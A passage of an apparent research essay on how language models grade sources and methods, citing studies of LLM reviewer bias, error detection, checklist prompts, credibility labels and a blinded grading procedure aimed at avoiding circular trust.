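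*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no such effect in two open-weight models that reviewed 165 conference submissions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave average scores of 7.43 with no authors shown, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones. The audits used different models, and Alharbi's obscure institutions were fictitious, so the models could not have learned a bias against them in training.

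Hiding a paper's authors can keep a famous university's name from raising the grade of a weak method. It doesn't prevent circular trust, because a reviewer who can still read the results can mark the paper down for contradicting the reviewer's beliefs. It also hides the source's record, which step 2 needs. One solution is to have one grader see the source's name and record but not the document, and another see the method but not the authors or results.

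Neither audit tested whether models mark down results they disagree with. Alharbi reversed some conclusions to contradict the rest of the paper, not the model's beliefs. Mahoney's design would be easy to repeat with a language model. An experimenter would first measure the model's belief on a question, then show separate copies of the model the same method with opposite results and compare how they rate the method.

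### Grading the source

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate the source. When Ashkinaze and colleagues did this in Learn2Discern, source discernment was 0.089. In a smaller test without the rating, two of the models scored 0.029 and 0.023. The rating therefore seems to help, but a site's reliability still has only a slight effect.

The models had also seen the site's figure before they rated the site. Asking for the rating in a separate conversation, without the figure, would fix this. Prompting the models to treat the task as Bayesian updating also improved source discernment, but it made them change their answers too much and give up correct ones more often.

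A system could instead look up an outside rating. The composite rating that Ashkinaze and colleagues used to score the models covers about 11,000 websites. The models' own ratings correlated with it at only 0.41, so looking up the score would correct many misjudgements. But having the score wouldn't make a model act on it, and none of the prompts in Learn2Discern tested whether models would.

Outside ratings miss most of the web, give a site one number for all subjects, and may lag behind a change of owner. A score of 0.7 also doesn't mean that a site is right 70% of the time, so anyone using scores in a formula first has to compare them with checked claims. Ratings can also reintroduce circular trust. If the raters marked a site down for denying H, a reader who uses their rating to dismiss that denial is relying on the raters' belief in H.

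Track records based on later outcomes avoid this problem, provided the disputed claim isn't among those counted. They also give a probability directly. But outcomes arrive slowly, and many claims never get a clear one. Even a record of 18 right out of 20 is compatible with a reliability from about 0.70 to 0.97. The checked claims may also be easier than the disputed one. A site could have an excellent record on football scores and still publish unreliable claims about medicine, so the record should come from claims of the same kind.

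### Grading the method

A new source has no track record, so it can be judged only by its method. Language models seem to be bad at giving papers an overall grade. In Alharbi's audit, human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. When the two models read the text without figures, their averages for every group of papers fell between 7.0 and 7.2, so a reader couldn't use those grades to decide which papers to discount.

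Narrower questions may work better. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini graded 832 predictions about future research without seeing which model had written them or whether they came true. It scored each from 0 to 3 on four fixed questions, including whether the prediction was testable and whether it named a specific method. The grades measured how specific the predictions were, not how likely they were to be right, so the study doesn't show that such grades track reliability.

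Specific instructions also help models find errors, though they still miss most of them. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 papers. The two models found 12.1% of them with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when told to check the abstract's numbers against the tables and the text against the figures. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising.

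Pradhan and Goley went further and gave models a checklist that named the exact flaws in their workplace chats. They call this deliberately unrealistic, because a real user wouldn't know the flaws in advance. The table shows the influence of the analyst who disagreed with the other three sources, on the same scale as before. The arrows go from the result without the checklist to the result with it.

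| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |

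The checklist improved discernment, since the difference in trust between valid and impossible statistics grew in all six models. Pradhan and Goley conclude instead that it produced general suspicion, because every model that trusted impossible statistics substantially less also trusted valid ones less. This describes Opus and Sonnet well, as both gave good evidence much less weight, but GPT-5.4 lost little of its trust in valid statistics. In the other three models, impossible statistics kept about the same influence or gained some.

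A less specific prompt, which told models to check that each source's statistics were consistent, did worse. It lowered Sonnet's trust in valid statistics by 0.17 and in impossible ones by 0.15.

In this trial the models had to check the analyst and produce an estimate in one response, with the analyst's conclusion in view. Step 2 would move the check to a separate conversation. To catch the impossible interval, the grader would need only the sample size and the interval's width, because an interval that narrow can't come from a sample that size unless the company keeps almost all of its customers or almost none. The grader should also answer a specific question, such as whether the interval is too narrow for the sample, because the models criticised every claim when simply asked to find problems.

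### Making the grade count

Grading a source well doesn't help if the model then ignores the grade, as several models did with the two observers' track records. Zhang and colleagues tried to change this by adding text just before the final question in each of their 500 scenarios. One addition restated the relevant facts in prose, including each observer's record. Another listed the same facts in a ledger, organised by source. A third added a general rule to the ledger, telling the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the evidence, whether reports were independent, and when events happened. For comparison, they also added irrelevant text of about the same length. The table shows the effect of swapping the two records, in percentage points.

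| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, but organising them as a ledger added little. Adding the rule to the ledger increased its effect by 39.2 and 47.2 points. These models could already identify the better record, so they seem to have needed an instruction to use that judgement in their answers.

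The gains measure influence rather than accuracy because the disputed cases had no correct answer. The rule also changed how the models used other evidence. In Qwen3.5-27B, it reduced the effect of an event's timing by 11.8 points, even though the rule mentioned timing. The smallest model still did not use the records, but it gave more weight to whether reports had separate origins. The researchers wrote the ledger, so its facts were always correct. If a model filled in the ledger after reading the conclusion, the entries could reflect its biases.

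*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Credibility-aware Generation, which labels documents as having high, medium or low credibility and trains a model to consider the labels when it answers. The trained models used the labels better than untrained ones and coped better as the share of bad documents grew. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses credibility scores without training the model, by reducing the attention that selected parts of the model give to documents with low scores.

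Both methods help with step 4 but depend on the labels they receive. In Credibility-aware Generation, a label can reflect a document's relevance or recency, which are different from its source's reliability. If a system assigned low labels to documents that contradicted the model, training the model to follow the labels would make circular trust worse.

A simpler option is to do the final calculation outside the model. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one strong piece of evidence at four different positions in a list of ten and compared the beliefs models stated afterwards. Models that forecast well overall did not always combine the same evidence consistently. A formula gives the same result whatever the order of the evidence, as long as it tracks how belief and trust are connected. The strongest models can also do such calculations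 accurately when the prompt supplies the numbers. The language model would then only have to read what the document claims.

### Objections to the procedure

One objection is that a study's method may reveal its conclusion. A study that searches health records for throat cancer after vaccination probably wouldn't have been in the news if it had found nothing. A model may also remember the study. GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote six of the ten papers that Howell and colleagues used, because earlier versions or news coverage had entered its training data. The team had to change the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name them. A model that remembers who wrote a paper may well remember what the paper found. Writing style can also give information away, and *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* warns that it may have revealed which model wrote each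 prediction.

A system can test for leaks by asking a fresh copy of the model to guess the hidden conclusion. If the copy guesses right much more often than chance, the system can show separate graders the document with each possible conclusion and average their grades. Suppose the Pennsylvania site gets 0.60 when its page names Shapiro and 0.90 when the page names Wolf. The average of 0.75 doesn't depend on which name the site gave, and it would lower belief in Wolf from 0.60 to 0.33. The difference of 0.30 measures how much the conclusion affected the grade. Swapping the conclusion works well for a name or a yes-or-no answer, but reversing the findings of a long paper could leave contradictions that themselves lower the grade.

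A harder objection is that the grader learned from the same text as the reader. A fresh copy of a model hasn't been shown this document's conclusion, but it will rate the publisher the same way. If training taught the model to distrust an outlet because the outlet denies H, hiding one denial leaves that distrust in place. Switching to another company's model may not help much, since models' ratings of news sites agree with each other far more than with experts' ratings. Models may also share gaps in their knowledge of methods. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that models trained mostly on published successes may be bad at recognising flawed work, and proposes an experiment to test this. Outcome records are the best protection, because a source can earn a good record even if every model distrusts it.

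Kelly's objection to the Independence principle, that setting the content aside might throw away evidence, also applies here, but the procedure sets the content aside only until step 4. Suppose the almanac that puts the Moon 400 kilometres away had a good record and a trust of 0.86. A reader who gives that distance one chance in a million would still be more than 99.99% sure that it was wrong. Trust in the tide tables would then fall to 0.83 in Olsson's model and much further in the Bovens–Hartmann model.

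Hiding a paper's conclusion also hides some flaws. A grader who can't see the conclusion can't notice that the paper's tables contradict it. The system could look for such contradictions after step 3 and lower the grade if it finds one, but it would have to check every document, including those that agree with the model, to avoid being as selective as Mahoney's reviewers.
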